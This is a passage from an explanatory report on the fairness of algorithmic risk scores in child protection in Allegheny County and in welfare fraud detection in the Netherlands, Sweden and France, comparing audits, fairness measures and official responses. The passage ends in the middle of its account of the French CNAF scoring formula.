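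State law requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse. The tool matters only for the remaining reports, mostly of neglect, where the county has a choice. These made up 85% of the reports studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), and the county investigated 44% of them. A call screener takes down the allegation, looks through the family's records and runs the tool. A supervisor makes the final decision.

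The tool uses county records on everyone connected with the report, including parents, other children in the home and alleged perpetrators. These include earlier reports and records from courts, jail, juvenile probation and the child's birth. Some versions also use records of mental health treatment and public benefits. Race is not an input. Screeners could already look up these records before 2016, but the county gave little guidance on using them and could not tell whether screeners had looked.

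The model uses these inputs to estimate the chance that, if the county investigates, a court will order the child's removal from home within two years. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the target as "safety issues so significant that a judge will order a child to be removed". Removal is a questionable proxy for harm because the same system that uses the tool makes the removal decisions, which may reflect its bias against poor families. The developers tried to answer this objection in 2020 by comparing scores with hospital visits for injuries, and reported more such visits among high-scoring children.

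The tool converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20. Each step covers 5% of the children in the test data. A score of 20 therefore puts a child in the top 5%, but courts remove fewer than half of the children with that score.

The screener sees one result for the whole household, based on the child with the highest score. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, gives the example of three children aged 5, 10 and 15 with scores of 5, 10 and 18. The allegation concerns only the five-year-old, but the whole family counts as high risk.

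If a child scores 18 or more and there is a child under 16 on the report, the screener sees a "high risk" notice instead of a number, and the county investigates unless a supervisor overrides that default. If every score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the tool recommends no investigation. In all other cases the screener sees the number and decides without a default. The investigators who later visit the family never see the score.

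### Is using public services a sign of risk?

Eubanks objects that the tool counts parents' use of public services against them, and says it confuses "parenting while poor with poor parenting". By her count, about a quarter of the first version's inputs were direct measures of poverty, such as receipt of food stamps.

The county replied in its list of frequently asked questions that for 45% of families, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families got without them. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) quotes this reply and reports a supervisor's counterargument that families on benefits also tend to have other public records, which may raise their scores. Both claims can be true, because the county compared families that were alike in other respects, but it usually knows more about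 poor families than about better-off ones.

The second version, introduced in November 2018, dropped at least some of the benefits data. According to the ACLU audit, the reason was a change in the data's format, and the model still had access to other inputs recording whether a family had ever been eligible for benefits.

The county's broader defence is that the alternative was worse. The ethics review it commissioned found the tool appropriate, mainly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. Screeners had always been able to see a family's history, and the developers wanted them to use it more consistently. This is a reasonable answer to the belief that screeners used to judge each call on its merits alone, but it doesn't address Eubanks's point that the county has no comparable history for families who can pay for private help.

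### What the score would do on its own

*A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening decisions* (2018) is an early study of Allegheny County's screening tool by its developers and Alexandra Chouldechova, who had earlier worked out the mathematics behind the COMPAS dispute. It describes how the developers built, tested and deployed the tool, and defends the tool's fairness partly by citing how well it ranked children by risk within each racial group.

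The ACLU's auditors object that this tests individual children's scores, while screeners see one result per household. Using reports from 2010 to 2014 and the version of the model in use in 2021, they found that Black and other children received most individual scores at similar rates. But the tool would have labelled 33% of Black households high risk, compared with 20% of other households. Family size does not fully explain this gap, since Black families also had higher scores on average than other families with the same number of children.

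The auditors also looked at inputs that stay on a family's record permanently. In 65% of Black households and 40% of others, someone had been in the county jail at some time, regardless of charge or conviction. Someone had been on juvenile probation in 27% of Black households and 9% of others. People linked to an alleged perpetrator with a record of public mental health or addiction treatment scored up to three points higher than people with otherwise identical inputs.

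The audit found that many of these inputs hardly improve the predictions, which may be its most useful finding for the county. Given one child whom a court later removed and one whom it didn't, the model gives the removed child the higher score about 74% of the time. When the auditors retrained it without the juvenile probation data, that figure fell from 73.9% to 73.7%. Dropping the mental health data and the other permanent markers as well lowered it by less than one percentage point in total. But among households with a probation record, the change cut the share that the model labelled high risk by over 10%.

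The audit measures demographic parity, so it does not show how much of the gap reflects a real difference in danger to children. It also covers only what the model would have recommended, not what screeners did. The auditors twice asked the county for comment but had received none before publication.

### Do screeners correct the score?

Cheng and colleagues compared the tool's advice with the county's decisions from August 2016 to May 2018. If the county had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else, it would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of White children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Screeners using the tool actually investigated 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points.

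The county then told the researchers that it used different data for its own analyses and sent them a corrected file. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated their full analysis with this file in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The gap was 17.9 points for the score alone and 7.1 points for the screeners, so the main finding held. But the score alone, which was 4.5 points more accurate than the screeners in the first analysis, was 2 points less accurate in the second. The researchers no longer think that their data can settle which is better.

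In 2021 the team watched and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors to find out how screeners narrowed the gap. Nine of the thirteen said the tool scored families too high if they had many public records and too low if they had few. In one case the tool gave a family a score of 20, but the caseworker wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody. Five caseworkers said they thought about race because neighbours and professionals report Black families too readily. Most others said they ignored race, and one supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome".

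Screeners may have largely ignored the score and carried on as before. In the corrected data, the gap was 7.8 points in the year and a half before the county had the tool, almost the same as the 7.1 points afterwards. The data therefore do not establish that humans repaired a biased score.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that screeners' decisions in Allegheny County moved closer to the tool's scores after 2016. The paper also examined a technical fault that had led the tool to show some wrong scores during its first year and a half. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, which suggests that they were checking it against what else they knew. This is good evidence that screeners can catch occasional errors. It is weaker evidence that they can catch errors built into every score, because they would have no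 correct scores to compare them with. The paper did not find that screeners followed the tool differently by race in a way that made existing disparities worse.

### Before and after the tool

A family facing investigation might care more about whether the county treats people more equally than it did before than about what the score would do alone. The county commissioned an initial study of this question from two Stanford researchers, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, titled *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019). They counted an investigation as accurate if it led to further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. According to Cheng and colleagues, the study found that the tool helped the county choose more accurately which families to investigate and narrowed the racial gap in investigations, but may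 have widened the racial gap in accuracy. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), the same study found no "large or consistent" racial differences in outcomes, which disappointed both supporters and critics.

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied a much larger set of 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the county adopted the tool, it was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only White children. That gap fell by 3.3 points after adoption. Among reports with the same risk score and similar allegations, the gap fell by about half, from 6.4 points to 3.3 points.

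The team also looked at removals within three months. Since investigators never see the score, it can affect removals only by changing which families they visit. The county investigates all abuse reports with or without the tool, so the team used those as a comparison. They estimated that the racial gap in removals fell by 1.7 percentage points, or 48%, but this result is statistically weak because it is significant only at the 10% level.

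Two of the three authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, built the tool and still work with the county, as the article discloses. The design also assumes that nothing else changed the gap in treatment between Black and White families at around the same time. The year-by-year figures are another reason for caution, because the overall gap fell sharply when the tool was introduced and then "rebounded over time". The reduction lasted only among reports scored 18 to 20, which the county now investigates by default. In this group the gap fell by 6 points, or 65%.

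### Why the studies disagree

| Source | What it compares | Reports from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLU | The tool's labels for Black and other households | 2010–2014 | 33% and 20% labelled high risk |
| Stapleton and colleagues | The score alone and screeners using it | 2016–2018 | A gap of 17.9 points for the score, 7.1 for screeners |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Screeners before and after the tool | 2010–2019 | A gap of 10.9 points, which fell by 3.3 |

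These results can all be right. Suppose the county receives 1,000 reports about Black families and 1,000 about White families, and 500 of the first group and 350 of the second get high scores. Investigating only the high-scoring families would produce a gap of 15 percentage points between the two groups' investigation rates. Before the tool, screeners investigate 60% of high-scoring Black families and 50% of high-scoring White families, along with 35% of the remaining Black families and 30% of the remaining White families. In total, they investigate 475 Black families and 370 White families, a gap of 10.5 points. The county then adopts a default that raises the rate to 70% for all high-scoring families and changes nothing else. It now investigates 525 Black families and 440 White families, a gap of 8.5 points.

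So a score can be more unequal than the screeners' own decisions and still make those decisions more equal, if the screeners used to treat families with the same score differently. In the invented county, decisions become more equal because screeners investigate more people of both races, and something similar seems to have happened in Allegheny. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the tool mainly increased investigations of the highest-scoring families, and they think it added White families in particular.

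Whether this is progress depends on how an investigation affects a child. The share of all reports in which the county declined to investigate and a child entered foster care within six months fell from 1.5% to 1.2% for White families and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black families. The share of false positives, meaning investigations with no removal within six months, also fell slightly for both groups but rose among the highest-scoring families. The developers argue that an investigation may get these families help even if no child is removed. Critics who consider the investigation itself harmful will not see investigating more White families as a benefit to Black families.

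Stapleton and colleagues still differ from Rittenhouse and colleagues on how much the gap narrowed. In Stapleton and colleagues' corrected data, it fell only from 7.8 points to 7.1. They counted children, and their data on the period before the tool start in 2015. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports, treated a report as Black if any child on it was, and used data starting five years earlier. The most defensible reading is that the default reduced unequal treatment of high-scoring families, and that its effect on the overall gap was modest and partly temporary.

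Evidence from outside Allegheny is mixed on whether a score can change much without a default. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports an experiment in Colorado that gave child protection workers access to a score at random. As Rittenhouse and colleagues describe it, access reduced hospital visits for injuries and narrowed racial gaps in contact with the agency, especially among low-risk children, though only 4% of the children in contact with it were Black. But *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026), a study of transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, found that they paid attention only to very high or very low scores. When a score clashed with their own view, they usually kept their view and said the algorithm relied too much on the past.

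### Use in 2026

Allegheny County still uses the tool. The county Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says the score estimates the likelihood of "harm" within two years, which is broader than the court-ordered removals it was built to predict. The department has also advised other places considering similar models. According to the ACLU audit, agencies in at least 11 states were using predictive tools in child welfare by 2021. Oregon has since stopped using one, and California abandoned plans for another, both at least partly because of officials' concerns about racial equity.

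## Dutch childcare benefits, student grants and Rotterdam's welfare score

The Allegheny tool had no input for race, but the Dutch tax authority scored parents partly on whether they had Dutch nationality for more than two years. Two other Dutch systems left nationality out and were still more likely to flag people from migrant families. The agency that pays student grants used three simple facts about each student. The city of Rotterdam used a model with 315 facts about each welfare recipient, including how well the person spoke Dutch.

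### Nationality in the childcare benefits model

Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid part of parents' day-care costs, from a third for high-income families to 96% for some low-income families. The tax authority pays in advance, works out later what the family was entitled to, and reclaims any excess. In 2013 it began using a "risk classification model" to choose which applications an official should check.

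Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains how the scoring worked. The developers built the model from past applications that had turned out to be correct or incorrect, and it scored each new application on several dozen indicators. It was "self-learning", meaning it could change with experience without anyone reprogramming it. The tax authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official, who did not know why they had scored so high. The authority suspended payments to the parents who had submitted those high-scoring applications.

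In *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million. One indicator the tax authority used to select applications for manual checks was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The ministry explained that this indicator came from the results of earlier checks. Combined with other indicators, it gave non-Dutch parents a higher chance of a manual check. The regulator found that the tax authority had used the indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, and called this discriminatory because it distinguished people by nationality without an objective justification.

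The regulator objected to the use of citizenship as an input, so its finding does not depend on any of the measures from the COMPAS dispute, such as whether the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch parents more often. The minister accepted the findings in September 2020 and said that this should never have happened. A year later, the government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rejects that argument, and it is hard to see how it could be right, since an applicant's score depended partly on their citizenship.

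However, the indicator cannot explain the whole disparity. It counted people as non-Dutch only if they had no Dutch nationality, so a parent with both Dutch and Moroccan nationality counted as Dutch. But according to Amnesty, the cabinet has admitted that the tax authority was also more likely to investigate people with dual nationality.

### Officials' searches and the recovery rules

What officials did without the model may be part of the explanation. When they suspected organised fraud, they searched their databases by nationality and usually requested second nationalities as well. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Officials referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". The data protection authority found that the searches were discriminatory and that the tax authority had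 unlawfully kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities until June 2020.

The recovery rules caused the ruinous debts. If a parent had not signed the contract with the day-care centre, or had paid her own share of the fees late or only in part, the tax authority could reclaim everything it had paid. Suppose day care costs €12,000 a year and a low-income family receives 96% of that, or €11,520, leaving it €480 to pay. If it pays only €400, it may have to return the full €11,520. A high-income family that makes the same mistake would owe about €4,000, because it received less.

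Officials could label a parent a fraudster for any error, however small. If she then owed more than €3,000, the tax authority automatically treated the error as deliberate or grossly negligent, and she could no longer repay in instalments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The tax authority also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for its new detection methods, which gave it a reason to keep reclaiming benefits. Amnesty describes families who lost their homes or went bankrupt, and marriages that ended under the strain.

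The model therefore influenced which parents came under suspicion, and the rules determined how much money those parents could lose. Without the nationality indicator, the tax authority would have checked a different mix of parents, but a family could still have lost its whole benefit over a missing signature. The harsh enforcement policy also dates from 2011, two years before the model. Amnesty calls the model a small but important part of the scandal, and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports considers the extent of its role unclear.

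### Fines and compensation

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud. The cabinet resigned the following month. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 of them had received the money. Amnesty objected that a fixed sum did not specifically address discrimination. Nearly 70,000 parents had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, and the government has since accepted more than half of them as victims.

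In 2022 the data protection authority imposed a second fine, of €3.7 million, over a blacklist on which the tax authority had recorded fraud alerts and information requests about at least 244,273 people. Officials consulted the blacklist when they built risk models. In December 2025, at the regulator's urgent request, the tax authority submitted a plan for testing its selection tools. The regulator assessed the plan in its *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026).

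### The student-grant checks

Dutch students could get a larger grant if they lived away from their parents, and some claimed it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023 the agency that pays the grants, known as DUO, used a risk score to help decide whose address to check. Nobody trained this classifier on past cases. It was a formula with a table of points, which Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, reproduce in full:

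risk score = education factor × (points for distance and age + adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for the lower levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. Students got more points the younger they were and the closer they lived to their parents. The adjustment applied only to some students aged 21 or over. A score of 60 or more meant "high risk".

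Two 20-year-old students who each live 6 km from their parents both start with 65 points. Their level of education then changes the score to 78 for a student in lower vocational education, which counts as high risk, and to 52 for a university student, which does not. The vocational student's score would have been 48 if she had lived 15 km from her parents.

DUO had no records of students' origins, so after people raised concerns, the national statistics office linked its own data on origin to DUO's files. *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen*, by the non-profit Algorithm Audit, examined each step of the process. In 2014, students with a non-European migration background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk rating, 6.2 times as likely to be picked by hand by staff for a home visit, and 3.0 times as likely overall to receive one (summarised in DUO, 2024).

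The formula thus accounts for only part of the disparity. Staff chose students registered within 2 km of their parents more often than expected from the risk scores, probably because of the instructions for manual selection. Human judgement made the disparity worse at DUO, whereas in Allegheny screeners' decisions were more equal than the score alone would have been.

Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work at Algorithm Audit, also tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without data on students' origin. They used a program to sort 214,599 students from 2014 by education, age and distance into groups with very different shares of high-risk ratings. In the group that fared worst, 50% of students were rated high-risk and an estimated 41% had a non-European background. In the group that fared best, the figures were 3% and 10%. The method can show an auditor which groups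 to investigate, but someone still has to find out who is in them.

These figures all measure demographic parity. They do not show whether misuse was equally common among students of different backgrounds, and DUO knew the true outcome for only the 3,179 students in the data whose cases its staff had reviewed.

### The government's admission and the repayments

On 1 March 2024, the Dutch education ministry admitted indirect discrimination and apologised, though it saw no evidence of direct discrimination. It relied on a study by the consultancy PwC, which found that DUO had probably checked applicants in neighbourhoods with many residents of migrant background more often than the risk profile justified. After the data on origin arrived, the ministry told parliament that the bias looked even stronger than PwC's study had suggested (Ministerie van OCW, 2024). Of the students who lodged objections,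 86% had a non-European background.

In written answers to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2024), the government conceded that type of education was not relevant enough to justify using it as a criterion. Distance is harder to assess, because the auditors found a consistent link between living near one's parents and misusing the grant, so the criterion did help to find misuse. But children of Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch parents live closer to their parents on average, so they faced more checks whether or not they had broken the rules. Amnesty International (2024) considers the profiling discrimination by race and socio-economic status. In response to the concern about education, the government said that the Dutch equal treatment act does not cover education.

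The data protection authority found that DUO never evaluated how the algorithm performed, according to the technology news site Computable. In November 2024 the government decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand that resulted from the risk-based checks, because DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully. It set aside €61 million for this, and DUO began repaying students in September 2025.

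On 2 April 2026 the Dutch education ministry accepted that the state was also liable for the damage these decisions had caused (Ministerie van OCW, 2026). It counted about 12,000 students who had received a home visit without further consequences, and about 10,000 who had then received a fine or repayment demand. Students in the first group will be offered €500. Those in the second will be offered €2,000 plus interest, or can ask for an individual assessment, which may result in a lower amount. Up to 4,000 others, whom DUO visited during trials between 2009 and 2012, have to come forward themselves. The ministry expects to spend €80 million, about half of it on administration, and to finish in 2030.

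Some of this money will go to students who really were living at home. The ministry accepts this because the state is liable for acting on unlawfully obtained evidence even when the accusation was true.

### How reporters obtained Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. In 2017 it began ranking them by risk of fraud with a model built by the consultancy Accenture, and each year it investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores. Some only had to supply documents, but investigators visited others at home, and in one case searched a mother's laundry and counted the toothbrushes.

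Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years asking governments across Europe for details of such systems. Of the dozens of cities the reporters contacted, only Rotterdam handed over the model itself and the code that had built it. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts summarising it instead, but the file accidentally included the underlying records, without names or postcodes. Feathers points out in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that the public learned how the model worked six years after its introduction, and only with the help of this accident.

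The model consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree applied up to nine yes-or-no questions to a person's data and produced a number, and the model combined the 500 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. The inputs did not include race or place of birth, but about 20 concerned language. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selecting people for checks by language as indirect discrimination by origin. WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), written jointly with Lighthouse Reports, adds that 54 inputs came from caseworkers' own assessments. In one field the software recorded only whether the caseworker had written anything, so a negative comment such as "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect on the score as a positive one.

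### Changing one trait at a time

The reporters ran two kinds of test. First they scored the people in the training data as they were and compared groups, which tests demographic parity. Then they made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. Since nothing else differed between the copies, any difference in the scores came from the model's use of gender.

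The two tests can give different results. In the original data, parents were a little more than twice as likely as non-parents to be among the top 10%. When the reporters changed the data so that everyone had one child, the share above the threshold rose only slightly. Most of the gap therefore came from other traits that are more common among parents, such as a past relationship. Women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's in the original data, but the difference grew to almost 0.02 when the reporters changed only gender, because women's other traits tended to lower their scores.

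Language made a larger difference. The same people were 2.2 times as likely to be flagged if their Dutch was poor rather than good. Being young raised scores more than any other trait, although the training data contained only 52 people under 27. A representative sample would have had about 880.

WIRED followed one invented person up the ranking, where the highest numbers mean the greatest risk and anyone above 27,000 might face investigation.

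| Profile | Places moved | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam | – | 16,815 |
| The same person as a woman | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| With two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

The same man would end up at 28,746 if he were a migrant who spoke Arabic but not Dutch, shared a flat in a mostly migrant neighbourhood, and had a caseworker who doubted that he would find work. The effect of each change depends on the person's other traits, because a decision tree may apply different tests to women and men. Migrant mothers ranked highest of the profiles the reporters built, and the model flagged them more than five times as often as single Dutch men.

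Testing a model by altering one trait can create people who hardly exist, such as someone well over 60 with a young child. It also misses proxies for that trait unless the tester changes them too. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (2025), van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that examining the model's categories against the history of Dutch welfare policy could have revealed its biases before the city used it. That is plausible for language, but the list of inputs would not have shown how little having a child mattered by itself, or how much being young did.

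### Weak predictions and the city's reply

Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. Random checks had found some breach of the rules in about 21% of cases. If the improvement applies to that figure, about 32 of every 100 people the model flagged had broken a rule. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell told the reporters that this was "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh given the 50% improvement, but "fraud" here included honest mistakes on forms, and finding the extra cases meant much more suspicion for some groups.

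The training data give another reason for doubt. They covered 12,707 people whom the city had investigated after random selection, anonymous tips or checks on everyone in a category, such as all men in one postcode. If neighbours reported women more often and those tips were more reliable than other leads, the model would have learned to link women with fraud even if women and men cheated equally often.

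Nobody outside the city government knows whether the flagged groups broke the rules more often. Rotterdam declined to release the labels showing who had broken a rule, so the reporters could not calculate precision or false positive rates for any group. They also had to use the training data, in which about half the people had broken a rule, rather than data on the whole welfare population.

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings. It said that its own tests had reached similar conclusions, that it had changed the inputs four times, and that it had stopped using the model in 2021 because it could not remove the bias. But that year a city councillor had insisted that there was no bias in the model's inputs or output. According to WIRED, external auditors had also warned that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. The city now considers the language inputs an unacceptable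 proxy for migrant background, although it notes that some people born in Rotterdam also read and write poorly. It defended the purpose of the checks, arguing that the sooner it discovers a change in someone's circumstances, the less that person may have to repay.

### The SyRI judgment

In May 2026 a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026). Six years earlier, a court had stopped one such programme, System Risk Indication (SyRI), on privacy grounds. Under a law that took effect in 2014, SyRI let public bodies combine their records on matters such as work, tax, housing, debts and benefits, and flag people who might be committing fraud. Van Schie and colleagues note that the authorities used it only in particular neighbourhoods, often ones with many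 residents of migrant background.

Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued the state. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that preventing benefit fraud is a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology for it. But it found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion into private life, because the law was not transparent enough and gave people too little protection. The state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so neither the court nor the people whose data SyRI used could check how it reached its results.

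The court saw a risk that SyRI would link fraud to low income or a migration background, particularly since the state had used it only in what it called problem districts. Without seeing the model, the court could not tell whether the state had dealt with that risk, and it did not rule that SyRI discriminated. It declared that the legislation had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal.

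## Sweden's parental benefit model and France's family benefit score

In Rotterdam, the reporters from Lighthouse Reports could see how the model scored people but not who had broken a rule. In Sweden, they obtained the results of thousands of investigations but never saw the model that prompted most of them. In France, they obtained the code of a national scoring system but hardly any results.

### How reporters got the Swedish results

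Parents in Sweden who stay at home with a sick child can claim temporary parental benefit from the Social Insurance Agency. In 2013 the agency began using machine learning to flag suspect applications. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish authorities urged to discontinue AI welfare system*, the highest-scoring cases went to a control department that handles suspected criminal intent, and lower-scoring ones went to ordinary caseworkers. Fraud investigators could search a parent's social media, obtain records from banks and schools, and interview neighbours.

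Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet spent three years asking the agency about its models. It refused to release the code, the inputs or even the number of people a model had flagged, saying that fraudsters could use the information. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* describes how the agency once refused to give the reporters figures it had already published in its annual reports. The reporters eventually got their data from the inspectorate that supervises the agency, which had concluded in 2018 that the model did not ensure equal treatment. The agency had rejected that conclusion.

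The data cover 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The model selected 5,082 of them, and the agency picked the other 1,047 at random. The data also show whether each investigation found a mistake in the application.

### Why the random sample matters

The 5,082 cases the model selected are enough to calculate precision but not the false positive rate. That rate also depends on how many people without mistakes the model did not select, and nobody investigated those people.

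The random sample can be used to estimate how many applications from men contained mistakes and how many were correct. Men made up 43.94% of the sample, so they probably filed about 429,600 of the year's 977,730 applications. Multiplying that figure by the share of sampled men with a mistake gives an estimate of how many of their applications contained one, and subtracting the result from the total for men gives an estimate of how many were correct.

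Women in the sample did not make more mistakes than men. The sample included only about 460 men and 590 women, so it could have missed a difference of a few percentage points, but a difference that small would barely affect the false positive rates. If women's true mistake rate were 25% instead of, say, 20%, the number of women without mistakes would be only about 6% smaller.

### What the results show

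| Groups compared | Chance of being flagged | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | Over 1.5 times as high | Over 1.7 times as high | 0.93 times as high |
| Foreign background compared with Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times |
| No university degree compared with a degree | Over 3.3 times | Over 3 times | 1.19 times |
| Income below the median compared with above | 2.97 times | Over 3 times | 1.09 times |

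A person has a "foreign background" if they or both of their parents were born abroad. The ratios compare small risks, since the model flagged only about one application in 190.

Precision, the share of flagged people who had made a mistake, was higher for people with a foreign background than for people with a Swedish background. It was also higher for people without a degree than for those with one, and for people on lower incomes than for those on higher incomes. The agency could therefore defend its flags as reliable, as Northpointe did for COMPAS, without contradicting the complaint about false positives.

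Women did worse on every measure in the table. Flags were less reliable for women than for men, and women who had made no mistake were more likely to be flagged than men who had made none. A higher rate of mistakes among women cannot explain this, because the random sample did not show one. The disparity by sex is therefore the strongest part of the reporters' case, although they could not tell which inputs caused it without the model's code.

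Lighthouse Reports also tested a measure called equal burden, from a paper by Petersen and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark. A model meets this standard if each group's share of the people flagged equals its share of the people who made mistakes, as estimated from a random sample. Women filed about 56% of applications and made no more mistakes than men, so they should account for at most about 56% of the flags. If the model selected them at 1.5 times the rate for men, they accounted for about 66%. The other three groups in the table also made up a larger share of the people flagged than of the people who made mistakes.

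### The agency's own fairness test

After the inspectorate's criticism, the agency designed a test of its own, which the reporters obtained through a freedom-of-information request.

- Step 1 compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model selected. The group fails if its share has at least doubled or halved, or has changed by more than 30 percentage points. If it passes, the agency does no further tests for that group.
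- Step 2 compares the group's share of the people selected with its share of the selected people who had made mistakes. The group fails if the two differ by more than 10 points.

If a group fails both steps, a unit in the agency's legal department decides whether to use the model anyway.

The reporters applied both steps to the 2017 data. Women passed the first easily, since their share rose from 56% to about 66%. They passed the second because the difference in precision was small, and women made up about 64% of the selected people with mistakes. Only people with degrees failed the first step, because their share had halved. They benefited from this and passed the second step, so the agency could have used the model unchanged.

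Lighthouse Reports objects that step 1 is so lenient that the model could select nearly four times as many women as men. This is roughly right, since men's share could fall from 44% to just over 22% without failing step 1, leaving about 3.5 women for every man. Because women also file more applications, a woman would be about 2.8 times as likely to be selected as a man.

Another objection, and a serious one, is that step 2 compares each group only with itself. Suppose women made up 66% of the people selected, and a flag was right 40% of the time for women and 60% of the time for men. Women would then make up 56% of the selected people who had mistakes, and the model would still just pass.

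The reporters also criticise the agency for skipping step 2 whenever a group passes step 1, but this made no difference here, because every group passed step 2. Their complaint that the test ignores combinations of traits, such as being a woman with a foreign background, is sound in principle. They could not check combinations themselves, because their data had a separate file for each trait.

A more basic problem is that neither step uses the mistakes found in the random sample. The agency had evidence that women made no more mistakes than men, but its test uses the sample only to count the women in it.

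### The agency's defence, and mistakes counted as fraud

The agency did not dispute the reporters' calculations. It replied that being selected is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. It told Computer Weekly that applicants entitled to the benefit will receive it whether or not the model flags them, and that a flag does not automatically lead to an investigation. It also said its models are more accurate than random selection.

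Human review may prevent a wrong refusal, but an honest parent whom the system flags is still investigated. People who were wrongly flagged complained of delays and legal hurdles in getting their money. The reporters asked the agency why it had created an equal treatment test if selection does no harm, and it said only that doing so was "appropriate".

The data do not show whether a parent made a mistake deliberately, so a recorded "mistake" is not proof of fraud. For its national estimates, the agency checked a random sample of applications and found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of them. It counted every application with two or more wrong days as fraud, although nobody had investigated intent. Under this rule, nearly a quarter of the faulty applications counted as fraud. With a cut-off of four days, the figure would have been just over 6%. The agency would not explain why it chose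 two days, saying the answer might help fraudsters.

Based on court figures, proven fraud appears to be much rarer. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 suspected frauds involving this benefit and referred 1,686 to the police. The next year, prosecutors reported outcomes in 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains.

### The model's withdrawal

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025 after reading the Lighthouse Reports article, among other material. The benefits agency replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), dated 18 November, closed the case because the processing IMY had meant to examine had ended, without ruling on whether the model had been lawful.

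According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency said it had stopped using the model for two reasons. It wanted to assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act, and employers now gave it absence data that it expected to be fairly accurate.

### How France scores 13.8 million households

The French family benefits fund, CNAF, has scored the households it pays since 2010. Its local offices use the scores to choose whom to check. Some checks involve only documents, while others allow an inspector to visit unannounced, question neighbours and go through bank records. After the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and the campaign group Changer de Cap fought for access, CNAF released the code of its earlier models. La Quadrature du Net published its own analysis, and *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine*, from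 Lighthouse Reports' work with the newspaper Le Monde, examined much of the same material.

The version used from 2014 to 2020 had 33 inputs. It assigned each possible answer a number of points between −0.81 and +0.89, and added them up to get a raw total, x. A standard formula turned the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Adding 0.89 to a total of zero raises the score from 0.5 to 0.71, but adding it to a total of −3 raises the score only from 0.05 to 0.11. A single answer therefore changes the score most for households near the middle of the scale.

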